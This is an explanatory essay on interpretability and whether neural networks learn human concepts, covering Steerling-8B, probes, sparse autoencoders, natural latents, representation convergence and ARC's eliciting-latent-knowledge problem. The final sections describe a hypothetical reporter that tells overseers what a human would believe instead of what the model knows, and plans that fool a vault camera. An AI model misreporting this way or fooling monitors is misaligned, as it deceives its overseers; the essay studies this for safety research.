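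| Pictures to choose from | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Pictures on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained models improved most on broad distinctions, where they agreed with the majority more often than people agreed with one another. This is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. The models also became less certain in cases where people took longer to answer. For broad distinctions, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

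Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. When models had to learn a new category from a single picture, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. One model had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. After retraining, it grouped lizards with other animals, so it could learn the category "animal" better from a picture of a lizard.

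This is good evidence that human judgements can reorganise a network and make it more useful. But retraining doesn't label any part of the network, so an engineer who wants to find "animal" still has to search for it, though the search may be easier now that the animals are close together. Similarity is also the wrong guide for some purposes. Most people would group an edible mushroom with a poisonous one that looks like it, but a safety test has to distinguish them. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models don't account for the context in which people judge similarity, that people in different cultures may judge differently, and that human judgements contain mistakes that a technical system should not always copy.

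### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, has applied the idea of a concept bottleneck to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

A language model has to write about almost anything, so a short list of concepts would leave out most of what it needs. Steerling-8B has about 33,700 named concepts, and also some 100,000 unnamed ones that it learned by itself. Just before the model produces a word, it has an internal state h, which is a long list of numbers. The model splits this into three parts:

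h = k + u + ε.

The named concepts contribute k, the unnamed concepts contribute u, and the residual ε is the remainder. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is and adds to the total. The last step from h to the score of each possible word also uses simple addition and multiplication, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each concept added to a word's score.

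Suppose the model is about to write "antibiotics". The concept "infection" might add 2.0 to the word's score, "medical advice" 0.5, the unnamed concepts together 3.0 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 6.0. A user can read the first two numbers and see part of the reason for the word.

The three parts always add up to exactly h because the residual is defined as whatever is left over, so they would do so even if somebody had assigned the 33,700 names at random. Since the sum is the same h that the model started with, splitting it does not change what the model writes unless somebody edits the concepts. Whether the split is informative depends on training. Guide Labs randomly removes the residual during training so that the model learns to work without it, and penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. To limit leakage, the training process at first replaces the model's concept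 activity with the correct labels, and does this less often as the model improves.

To get the labels, Guide Labs built an automated system called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents. A program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The company then discarded the incoherent clusters and merged those with nearly the same meaning. A smaller model applied the resulting concepts to 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Each Atlas concept has a name, a one-sentence description and a list of typical words. Unlike a concept in Cyc, it does not come with facts that engineers could use to check whether the model has learned it correctly.

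The labels apply to whole passages. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three words, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training compares only this combined number with the passage's label, so the model must learn which word expresses the concept without word-level labels.

The company had people check a sample of the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged 17% to be noise. In a second test, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

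The automatic names describe the word lists well, at least for these 34 concepts. The labels on the text fit less well: another language model rated their relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5. Neither test shows that Steerling-8B uses a concept in the sense its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept named "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. The concept's reported effect on each word would still be correct, but its name would be incomplete.

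Guide Labs measures how much of the model's output passes through concepts, counting named and unnamed concepts together. In the "antibiotics" example, concepts contribute 5.5 of the 6.0 points, so the score is 92%, but named concepts contribute only 42%. If "infection" and "medical advice" had together contributed only 0.5 points and the unnamed concepts 5.0, the score would still be 92%, with only 8% coming from named concepts. People can try to name the unnamed concepts later. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026), an article by the company's chief executive, mentions one for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. Until somebody names the rest, a model can score high even if people can't interpret most of it.

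Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation, and report that adding concepts carries a small penalty that does not grow with scale. If this pattern holds, the method would be practical for much larger systems, but an 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Outsiders can download Steerling-8B and repeat the benchmarks, but they would find it harder to check the penalty because Guide Labs did not include the training code in the release.

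Users can also edit the concepts to change what the model writes. To suppress a concept, they lower the scores of the words it makes more likely. However, simply subtracting the concept also raises the scores of the words it makes less likely. When the developers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They fixed this by allowing the edit only to lower scores.

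According to Adebayo, suppressing concepts reduced the share of harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than retraining the model on 10,000 labelled examples. These figures also come from the company. The result suggests that the named concepts influence what the model writes. Some of the remaining harmful content may have come through unnamed concepts, which users would find hard to suppress because they would not know which ones to choose.

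A user in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The architecture partly answers this, because an active concept always contributes to the words' scores. But the model calculates concept activity from h, which already contains the results of all its earlier processing, so it could select "antibiotics" first and activate "infection" as a result. Madsen and colleagues claim only that people can trace certain contributions to the model's output, not that they can understand the entire model.

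Other researchers have begun to use these contributions. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examines what changed inside Steerling-8B when examples in its prompt made it more overconfident about questions such as which illness causes a headache and tiredness. The concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly general ones about procedures and reasoning, not medical ones. This is a useful clue to the source of the overconfidence, but the experiment did not test whether the concepts' names are accurate.

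### Probes

Most existing networks were trained without concept labels, so researchers have to look for concepts in them afterwards. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one named concept in a network's internal activity without changing the network.

Suppose a network reads patients' notes and predicts what doctors will prescribe, and researchers want to know whether it represents infection. They run it on 1,000 notes, half from patients with an infection, and record its internal activity as numbers for each one. They train a probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of infection. Training adjusts only the probe's weights. If the probe then gets 95% of new notes right, the network's activity must contain information about infection.

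The network may not use that information, though. Its activity probably also contains the first letter of the patient's name, because the name appears in the notes. A probe might read this letter perfectly even if the letter makes no difference to the prescription. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies of this problem, including one in which probes extracted features that the network encoded but did not use for its predictions. In other studies, probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised representations.

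Researchers can test whether the network uses the direction that the probe has identified by shifting the network's activity along it. If a shift towards "infection" makes the network start predicting antibiotics, the direction can affect the prescriptions it predicts. Madsen and colleagues argue that even this does not show that the network relies on the direction in normal use. A large enough shift could put the network in a state that never occurred in training, where its behavior might reveal little about how it usually works.

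Guide Labs sells an alternative to probes, so it has an interest in emphasising their weaknesses. But a network can contain information without using it, which limits what a probe can establish about a world model. A probe also covers only one concept and doesn't estimate how much of the network's behaviour that concept explains. Byrnes's proposal to run tens of thousands of classifiers would detect many more concepts, but would still miss any that nobody had thought to label. Probes for truth may also fail on new kinds of statements.

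### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts without naming them in advance. It is a second, smaller network trained to represent the first network's activity as a sum of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it. They have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviours that matter for safety.

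A network can represent more concepts than it has numbers in its activity by letting the concepts overlap, so looking at individual numbers would not work as well as using an autoencoder. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It could describe an activity of (0.6, 0.8) either as 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B or as C. Training rewards it for using few features, so it uses C, and people see one concept instead of a mixture of two.

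If the autoencoder had learned only A and B, it could still have described this activity perfectly, so a good reconstruction does not show that the network uses the autoencoder's features. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders that started from different random numbers found different sets of features. In the same experiments, autoencoders with largely random features did as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, including tests of whether people can interpret the features and whether editing them changes the network's behaviour as intended. If random features can pass these tests, passing them is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

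In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of recognising when a user's request to a language model has a harmful purpose. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse than ordinary probes, particularly on kinds of requests that had not appeared in training. The team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders, though it did not conclude that they were useless.

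This test involved finding a concept that people could already name and had labelled examples of, which is what probes are good at. Autoencoders might still be better at revealing concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which neither probes nor a reference world-model can do.

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder leaves out by replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the network's predictions become. But the result reflects all the features together, including those that nobody has been able to name. As with Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts, the share of the network's activity that people can interpret may be much smaller than the share the features capture.

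### Whether a readable world model would be enough

Probes and autoencoders deal with concepts one at a time, but Thane Ruthenis hoped to decode all of them together. In his essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, written more than two years before he proposed the standalone symbolic model, he argues that people could make an advanced AI system safe if they could read and edit its whole world model, even if its goals, plans and habits remained unreadable.

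If engineers could find the part of a chemical plant control system's world model that represents toxic fumes, they could train the system to control the fumes themselves rather than the gauge readings. Ruthenis suggests two further options for a system that has already acquired bad goals. Engineers could keep the world model, discard everything else and train a new decision-making component on top of it. Or they could write a program by hand that searches the world model for good plans. Neither the new component nor the program would inherit the old system's goals.

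Ruthenis gives two main reasons for thinking that people could read the world model. One is that machines and people may arrive at many of the same concepts. The other is that the concepts in the world model may all have the same format. A system that makes plans can't predict which facts it will need. For example, a plan about money may depend on the weather. Its planning component must therefore be able to use any concept in the world model, which is easiest if they share a format. Someone who worked out that format could decode the entire world model at once. Ruthenis sees no reason to expect such consistency in a system's habits or goals, which people might have to decode one by one.

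The essay also describes evidence against this. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but did not mention the tower when writing about Rome. If the model had kept its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have worked in both directions. Ruthenis thinks that researchers may have failed to find the unified world model, or that only more capable systems will develop one. Either is possible, but the case for decoding everything at once remains theoretical until somebody finds a unified format.

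Some readers also doubted that the world model would contain the right concepts. Ruthenis notes that a system can sort people by profession, nationality or political beliefs, and that each choice leads to different general concepts. One commenter pointed out that several versions of a concept may roughly match the human one, and that training determines which the system learns. Engineers might then need to influence how the system learns as well as read the result. Another commenter was optimistic about finding objects such as chairs but pessimistic about finding human values, because researchers have many promising ideas for identifying chairs and far fewer for values.

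A third commenter proposed avoiding the decoding problem by building a world model from ordinary language, equations and computer code, which a language model would read and update. In reply, someone guessed that this would need orders of magnitude more computation than will exist in the near future. People reason explicitly much more slowly than they react by instinct, and this system would have to run an entire language model for each step of every query. The text would also tend to drift towards wordings that people can't follow, and forcing it to stay readable would make the system even slower.

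The reply includes no calculation, but the extra computation is easy to explain. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it processes, whereas a specialised program can check whether a tank is full with a single comparison. Current language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers can evidently supply some of this computation. However, a chain of reasoning about one question is much shorter than a written account of everything the model knows.

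Adding named concepts to a model can take few extra parameters if the concepts stay in numerical form. In Steerling-8B, the part that handles concepts takes up only 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. But the concepts only describe the last step before the model produces each word, and most of the remaining 96% is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

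## Do machines and people arrive at the same concepts?

Engineers who search a network for the concept of infection assume the network has that concept, or one close to it. Supporters of this assumption think the world makes some concepts useful to anyone trying to predict it, so good predictors will tend to develop the concepts people already use. Sceptics expect machines to develop concepts that people lack, particularly once the machines predict better than people.

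The answer affects how much verified data people need. Suppose a machine has a million internal variables and one of them corresponds to infection. Each well-chosen yes-or-no label can rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 20 labels would be enough to find the right one. If none of the variables corresponds to infection, the concept might be, to the machine, an arbitrary division of 1,000 patients into two groups. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such divisions, and even after 999 labels the last patient could belong to either group. Real cases fall in between, but a modest human-verified dataset can help only if the machine already has a fairly short list of candidates.

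People seem to have a list of possible meanings before they learn the words for them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word.

### Natural abstractions and the "daytime" example

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is the main proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the reference world-model, at first thought Wentworth's research was about objects in three-dimensional space. He objected that "daytime" is hard to describe in those terms.

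Wentworth replied that a natural concept doesn't have to be located anywhere. If you measure the light outside your house and outside your office, the readings rise and fall together. The information they share, as it changes over time, is what we call daytime.

A natural latent is a precise version of this idea. Let X and Y be two parts of the world, such as the light readings at the house and the office. A latent variable L is a natural latent over X and Y if it meets two conditions:

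- **Mediation:** P(X, Y | L) = P(X | L) × P(Y | L). Once you know L, learning X tells you nothing more about Y.
- **Redundancy:** L = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g. You can work out L from either part alone.

For example, suppose that it is day half the time, and that each sensor reads "bright" 99% of the time by day and 1% of the time at night. The errors are independent, because they come from things like a lorry parked beside one sensor or a lamp above another. If you don't know the time, the chance that the office sensor reads "bright" is 50%, and learning that the house sensor reads "bright" raises it to 98%. If you already know that it is day, the chance is 99% whatever the house sensor reads, so daytime satisfies mediation. It also comes close to satisfying redundancy, because you can infer whether it is day from either reading alone with 99% confidence. A third sensor at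 the railway station would fit the same pattern, but one in a windowless cellar would not, because its readings don't depend on whether it is day.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can estimate it precisely from any small chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no information about another chunk some distance away. This fits Norsen's view that temperature remained the same concept while the theory of it changed.

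### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the two sensors. The theorem assumes that they divide the observations into X and Y in the same way and make the same predictions about them. Their latent variables may differ, but both must satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

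The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two readings are independent. Alice can calculate L from either reading and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so each value of Bob's variable determines a single value of L.

For the other direction, Bob could use the house reading itself as his latent variable. It satisfies mediation because once he knows the house reading, seeing it again tells him nothing more about the office. It can determine Alice's variable only if she could work hers out from the house reading alone. The same argument applies to the office reading, so her variable must satisfy redundancy.

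The theorem also covers approximate cases. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In the daytime example, a single reading leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is day. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, it leaves at most twice that, 0.16 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many small observations into a few large ones. With three sensors in each half of the town, the bound falls to about 0.005 bits.

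This is a mathematical result about a question that people usually discuss only in words, but it supports the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it may seem to. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist, and the theorem does not show that human concepts are natural latents. During a total solar eclipse, every light sensor in the town reads dark, but most people would still say that it was daytime. The information the sensors share is closer to "it is light outside" than to "it is daytime". Adding a clock at each location might recover the ordinary concept, but somebody would have to know to add it.

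The theorem also guarantees little about where in the machine the concept is. Suppose that X is a long video taken outside the house and Bob is a machine whose only latent variable is the video itself. That variable determines whether it is day, as the theorem guarantees, but Bob has no separate variable for daytime. An engineer who wanted one would still have to work out how to tell day from night in a video. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that a system with limited capacity to pass information between X and Y should tend to represent a natural latent, because a natural latent contains the least information that can account for the connection between them. They offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem, and it is the part of the case that experiments most need to test.

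### Concepts that people do not have yet

Wentworth agrees with Byrnes that advanced AI systems will have concepts new to people, but he is more confident that people could learn them. He says someone who grew up in a desert tribe might have no concept of snow but could understand it after seeing some.

Byrnes answered with the example of an "em", a human mind running as software. Someone hearing of ems for the first time would have to decide whether to care about their welfare. They might look for analogies, read some philosophy and notice their own reactions to different cases. Byrnes doubts that this process is separate from the rest of human thinking, so a machine would need to reproduce a great deal of human psychology to predict its result. Wentworth expects, though not confidently, that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest, and the two did not settle the matter.

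Snow is a favourable example for Wentworth, because people in the desert have the same eyes and brains as people in the Arctic. Chess is a harder test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a 2025 study, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were unusual in human play. They kept those that another network could learn from examples, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's moves in these positions, the grandmasters did better on new positions that involved the same concepts.

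AlphaZero had found useful ideas that some of the world's best players had apparently missed, and the players were then able to learn at least some of them. But only four players took part, and practice with this kind of puzzle might explain some of their improvement. The researchers also discarded concepts that another network could not learn from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. Chess players also share a board and a set of rules with AlphaZero, while a machine that models the immune system might have concepts for which people have no such starting point.

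### Whether networks represent things alike

Most of the experimental evidence compares neural networks with one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and text are like different shadows of the same world.

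"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks than for a network that does one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

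Huh and colleagues also work out a case in which convergence follows mathematically. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations come from nearby moments. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)].

If foxes appear in 1% of all scenes but 10% of forest scenes, the value for "fox" and "forest" is log 10, or about 2.3. Counting captions gives the same value as counting photographs if every photograph and caption records its scene completely. But real captions leave things out, and no photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is Huh and colleagues' own example.

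To test the hypothesis on real networks, they used a score based on nearest neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then made the same kind of list for its caption using a language model. The score is the average fraction of entries that the two lists share. Language models that predicted text better also had higher scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

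The highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16, meaning their lists of nearest neighbours shared fewer than two entries in ten. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with about a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether the remaining mismatch is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that missing information explains some of the mismatch.

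Later research has weakened the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width. If a network describes each of a thousand pictures with several thousand numbers, some of its patterns will match another network's by chance. Depth also matters, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 24 and 40 layers, that means picking the highest of 960 scores, which is more likely to be high by chance than a single score.

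The correction is to repeat the comparison many times, shuffling the captions each time so that they no longer match their pictures. If the real score is 0.30 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.25, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. A real score below 0.25 would count as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each kind of similarity correlated with the language models' ability.

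| What the measure compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape after rotation and scaling (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Which items are nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models are increasingly alike in which things they represent as close together, but Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the models' overall arrangements are alike. Even among close neighbours, the distances differed between models. Gröger and colleagues call the remaining claim, that models converge on which things are neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

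Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies reach different verdicts largely because they use different criteria of similarity, which range from weaker to stronger. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they look at small neighbourhoods or the whole arrangement. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers also have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging on.

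Some of the similarity comes from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models less alike. Their average similarity on the CKA measure was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. The trained models, which had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, also disagreed in their reasoning more than the similarity of their representations would suggest. The paper compares them to mammals, whose brains process visual edges in similar ways but use the results differently. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable, so the exact figures are uncertain, but any claim that training produces convergence still needs a comparison with untrained networks.

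### Why similar representations may not be shared concepts

Two networks can have the same nearest neighbours for every input and still represent different things. In the chemical plant, a network that tracks toxic fumes and one that tracks only the gauge would represent the same situations as similar while the gauge worked. Comparing them on a year of ordinary records might therefore show perfect agreement.

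*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection in philosophical terms, arguing that similar internal structure doesn't determine what a representation is about. It suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would require studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

Most of these comparisons also leave out people. In one exception, Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does, and they got a similar arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a broader test of whether the factors thought to make networks converge also make them more similar to human brain activity. However, similar activity in a brain and a network could also reflect something that merely accompanies the concept of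 interest.

Most tests also use still pictures or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states that convergence among models that predict the results of actions is largely unexplored.

### Planets, forces and board games

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network had learned a particular human concept by looking at how it learned new tasks. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

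Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would go by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton explained the paths with a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r². If the network had acquired something like Newton's concepts, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits and trained it to predict the rest, but it did badly.

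They then trained the network on force in a larger set of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the search method could find the law when a predictor had learned it.

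The researchers also studied the board game Othello. They trained five types of network on transcripts of games until at least about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. Then they randomly assigned each board position a 0 or a 1, trained the networks on some of these labels, and checked how they labelled other sequences of moves. A network that represents the game as board positions should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

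Training on game transcripts did not help the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its score for treating identical boards alike was about 0.70 with or without that training, and its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The other four types of network got better at treating identical boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation. The networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board usually had the same legal moves as the right one. The network needed only a list of legal moves to do its original task. People can understand such a list, but it isn't the concept the researchers were looking for. A probe that found traces of the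 board in the network's activity would not have shown whether the network used the board or the list.

These experiments come closer to testing shared concepts than the Platonic ones do, because they check what a network does with a few new examples. But they are weaker evidence about large AI systems. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among networks that perform many tasks, and training a network only on orbits does little to make it represent forces. Even so, the network's nearly perfect predictions did not reveal that it lacked Newton's concepts.

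Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up. The designers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds in the network's internal map of space. A network that doesn't accurately represent how far apart two bodies are can't find a force that depends on distance. More bins made the problem worse. In a simpler one-dimensional test, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

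Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's concepts, they also had to restrict how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

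A network given only the most recent positions can't fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit, and Liu and colleagues report that such a network learned to represent the force. When given a long history, the same kind of network fitted ellipses instead.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a network to use a particular human concept, because none of the three changes builds the law of gravity into the network. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted and could keep changing the design until the network learned it. Their main simulated dataset was also easier than the original because the sun's mass was fixed. The most interesting result for the question of convergence is that ellipses and forces both allowed accurate prediction. People have used both concepts, and the length of the network's memory determined which one it learned.

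### An experiment that would separate the two views

Neither a high similarity score nor a failure on orbits is enough to show how general-purpose AI systems form concepts. A better experiment would start with pairs of concepts that usually, but not always, go together, such as daytime and brightness, or toxic fumes and a gauge reading. Researchers would teach a network one concept from each pair using perhaps 20 verified examples in which the two agree. They would then test it on cases where the two differ, such as eclipses, floodlit stadiums and broken gauges.

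People would get the same examples with an invented word instead of "daytime", which would reveal the answer. If most people extended the new word to eclipses and the network did not, the network would have picked out a different concept. Researchers would repeat the test with networks of different designs and levels of ability, and with untrained networks as a comparison. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, better predictors will need fewer examples to agree with people. Agreement that levels off or falls as prediction improves would be evidence for divergence.

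That would test whether machines have our concepts, but Byrnes also worries about concepts that only machines have. To study those, researchers could repeat the chess experiment without first discarding the concepts that are hard to teach. They would choose the internal variables that contribute most to a network's predictions, try to explain each one to experts, and record how many the experts learned and how long it took. This would be most useful in subjects where machines already predict better than people, such as the shapes of proteins, because we would learn little about the concepts Byrnes has in mind from agreement about cats and chairs.

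## Does grounding in checkable facts extend to what people cannot check?

A human-verified dataset contains only cases that people could verify. But people most need an AI system's answers in cases they cannot verify, such as when a plan is too complicated for anyone to tell whether it will do harm. Methods that teach a system human concepts from verified examples therefore depend on how the system extends those concepts to cases nobody can check.

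### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, made this problem well known with *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes an AI system that operates a vault's locks and machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video people would like.

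Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos would look equally good. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must account for the picture, so its internal activity probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a system to report information like this.

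Developers could add a component called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. This training might produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's world model represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person who watched the video would believe.

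Suppose the developers have 1,000 labelled cases. The diamond stays in the vault in 700 of them. In the other 300, a thief takes it in plain view or tampers with the camera so clumsily that everybody notices. In 50 of the next 1,000 cases, a thief fools the camera completely.

| Cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 700 labelled, diamond stays | 700 correct | 700 correct |
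| 300 labelled, obvious theft | 300 correct | 300 correct |
| 50 later, fooled camera | 50 correct | 0 correct |

Training only compares answers on the labelled cases, where the two reporters give identical answers, so more cases of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Suppose we start out thinking a human simulator is four times as likely as a direct translator. Each new label multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two reporters gave it. That ratio is always 1, so the odds are still four to one after a million labels. Setting some labelled cases aside as a test would not reveal the difference either.

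Errors in the labels make the problem worse because training then favours the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes. If a fake diamond fooled the people who labelled five of the 1,000 cases, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 995.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers, which excludes questions such as whether a diamond that someone has ground to dust is still in the vault. They count a failure only if the system understands the question, has the information to answer it and still gives a plainly wrong answer.

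### Getting labels for harder cases

An obvious remedy is to collect labels for cases where the video is misleading. A trusted person could stage thefts, try to fool the people watching and then label the cases truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the trusted person exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the case wrong, so training would disfavor that reporter.

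However, training could produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would fit the new labels as well as a direct translator does, but would still miss an attack that relies on a transistor property nobody knows about.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more about transistors, then stage and label thefts that use what they learned. This would help as long as the assistants could teach people everything the predictor had learned. Christiano and colleagues doubt that assistants could do this at a low enough cost. A network that predicts how proteins fold might cost much less to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds that way. If developers have to choose between the two, they may end up with predictions that nobody can explain.

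A more speculative method, imitative generalization, would search directly for the changes to people's world models that most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the best model would have no part that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but would again have to find the diamond in an unfamiliar world model.

Christiano and colleagues reject each of these methods because they can describe a possible system on which it would fail. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. They set this very demanding standard because they worry that a method tested only on current systems could fail soon after systems surpass people. Most vault owners would welcome staged thefts if they reduced the number of undetected thefts from 50 to 5. But the remaining five would be the ones people understood least, and a system that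 searches through many plans for a good-looking video might repeatedly find plans of that kind.

### Penalising the human simulator

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers could try to favour the direct translator based on how it calculates them, for example by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to locate the relevant facts in the predictor.

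Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. For a small predictor, the direct translator takes only 2 million bits, so the penalty favours it. A larger predictor might represent the vault as individual atoms, or in some way that nobody has thought of, and translating that into "the diamond is in the vault" might take 15 million bits. The human simulator would still take 10 million, because the people it simulates are no more complicated than before. For the more capable predictor, the penalty would therefore favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

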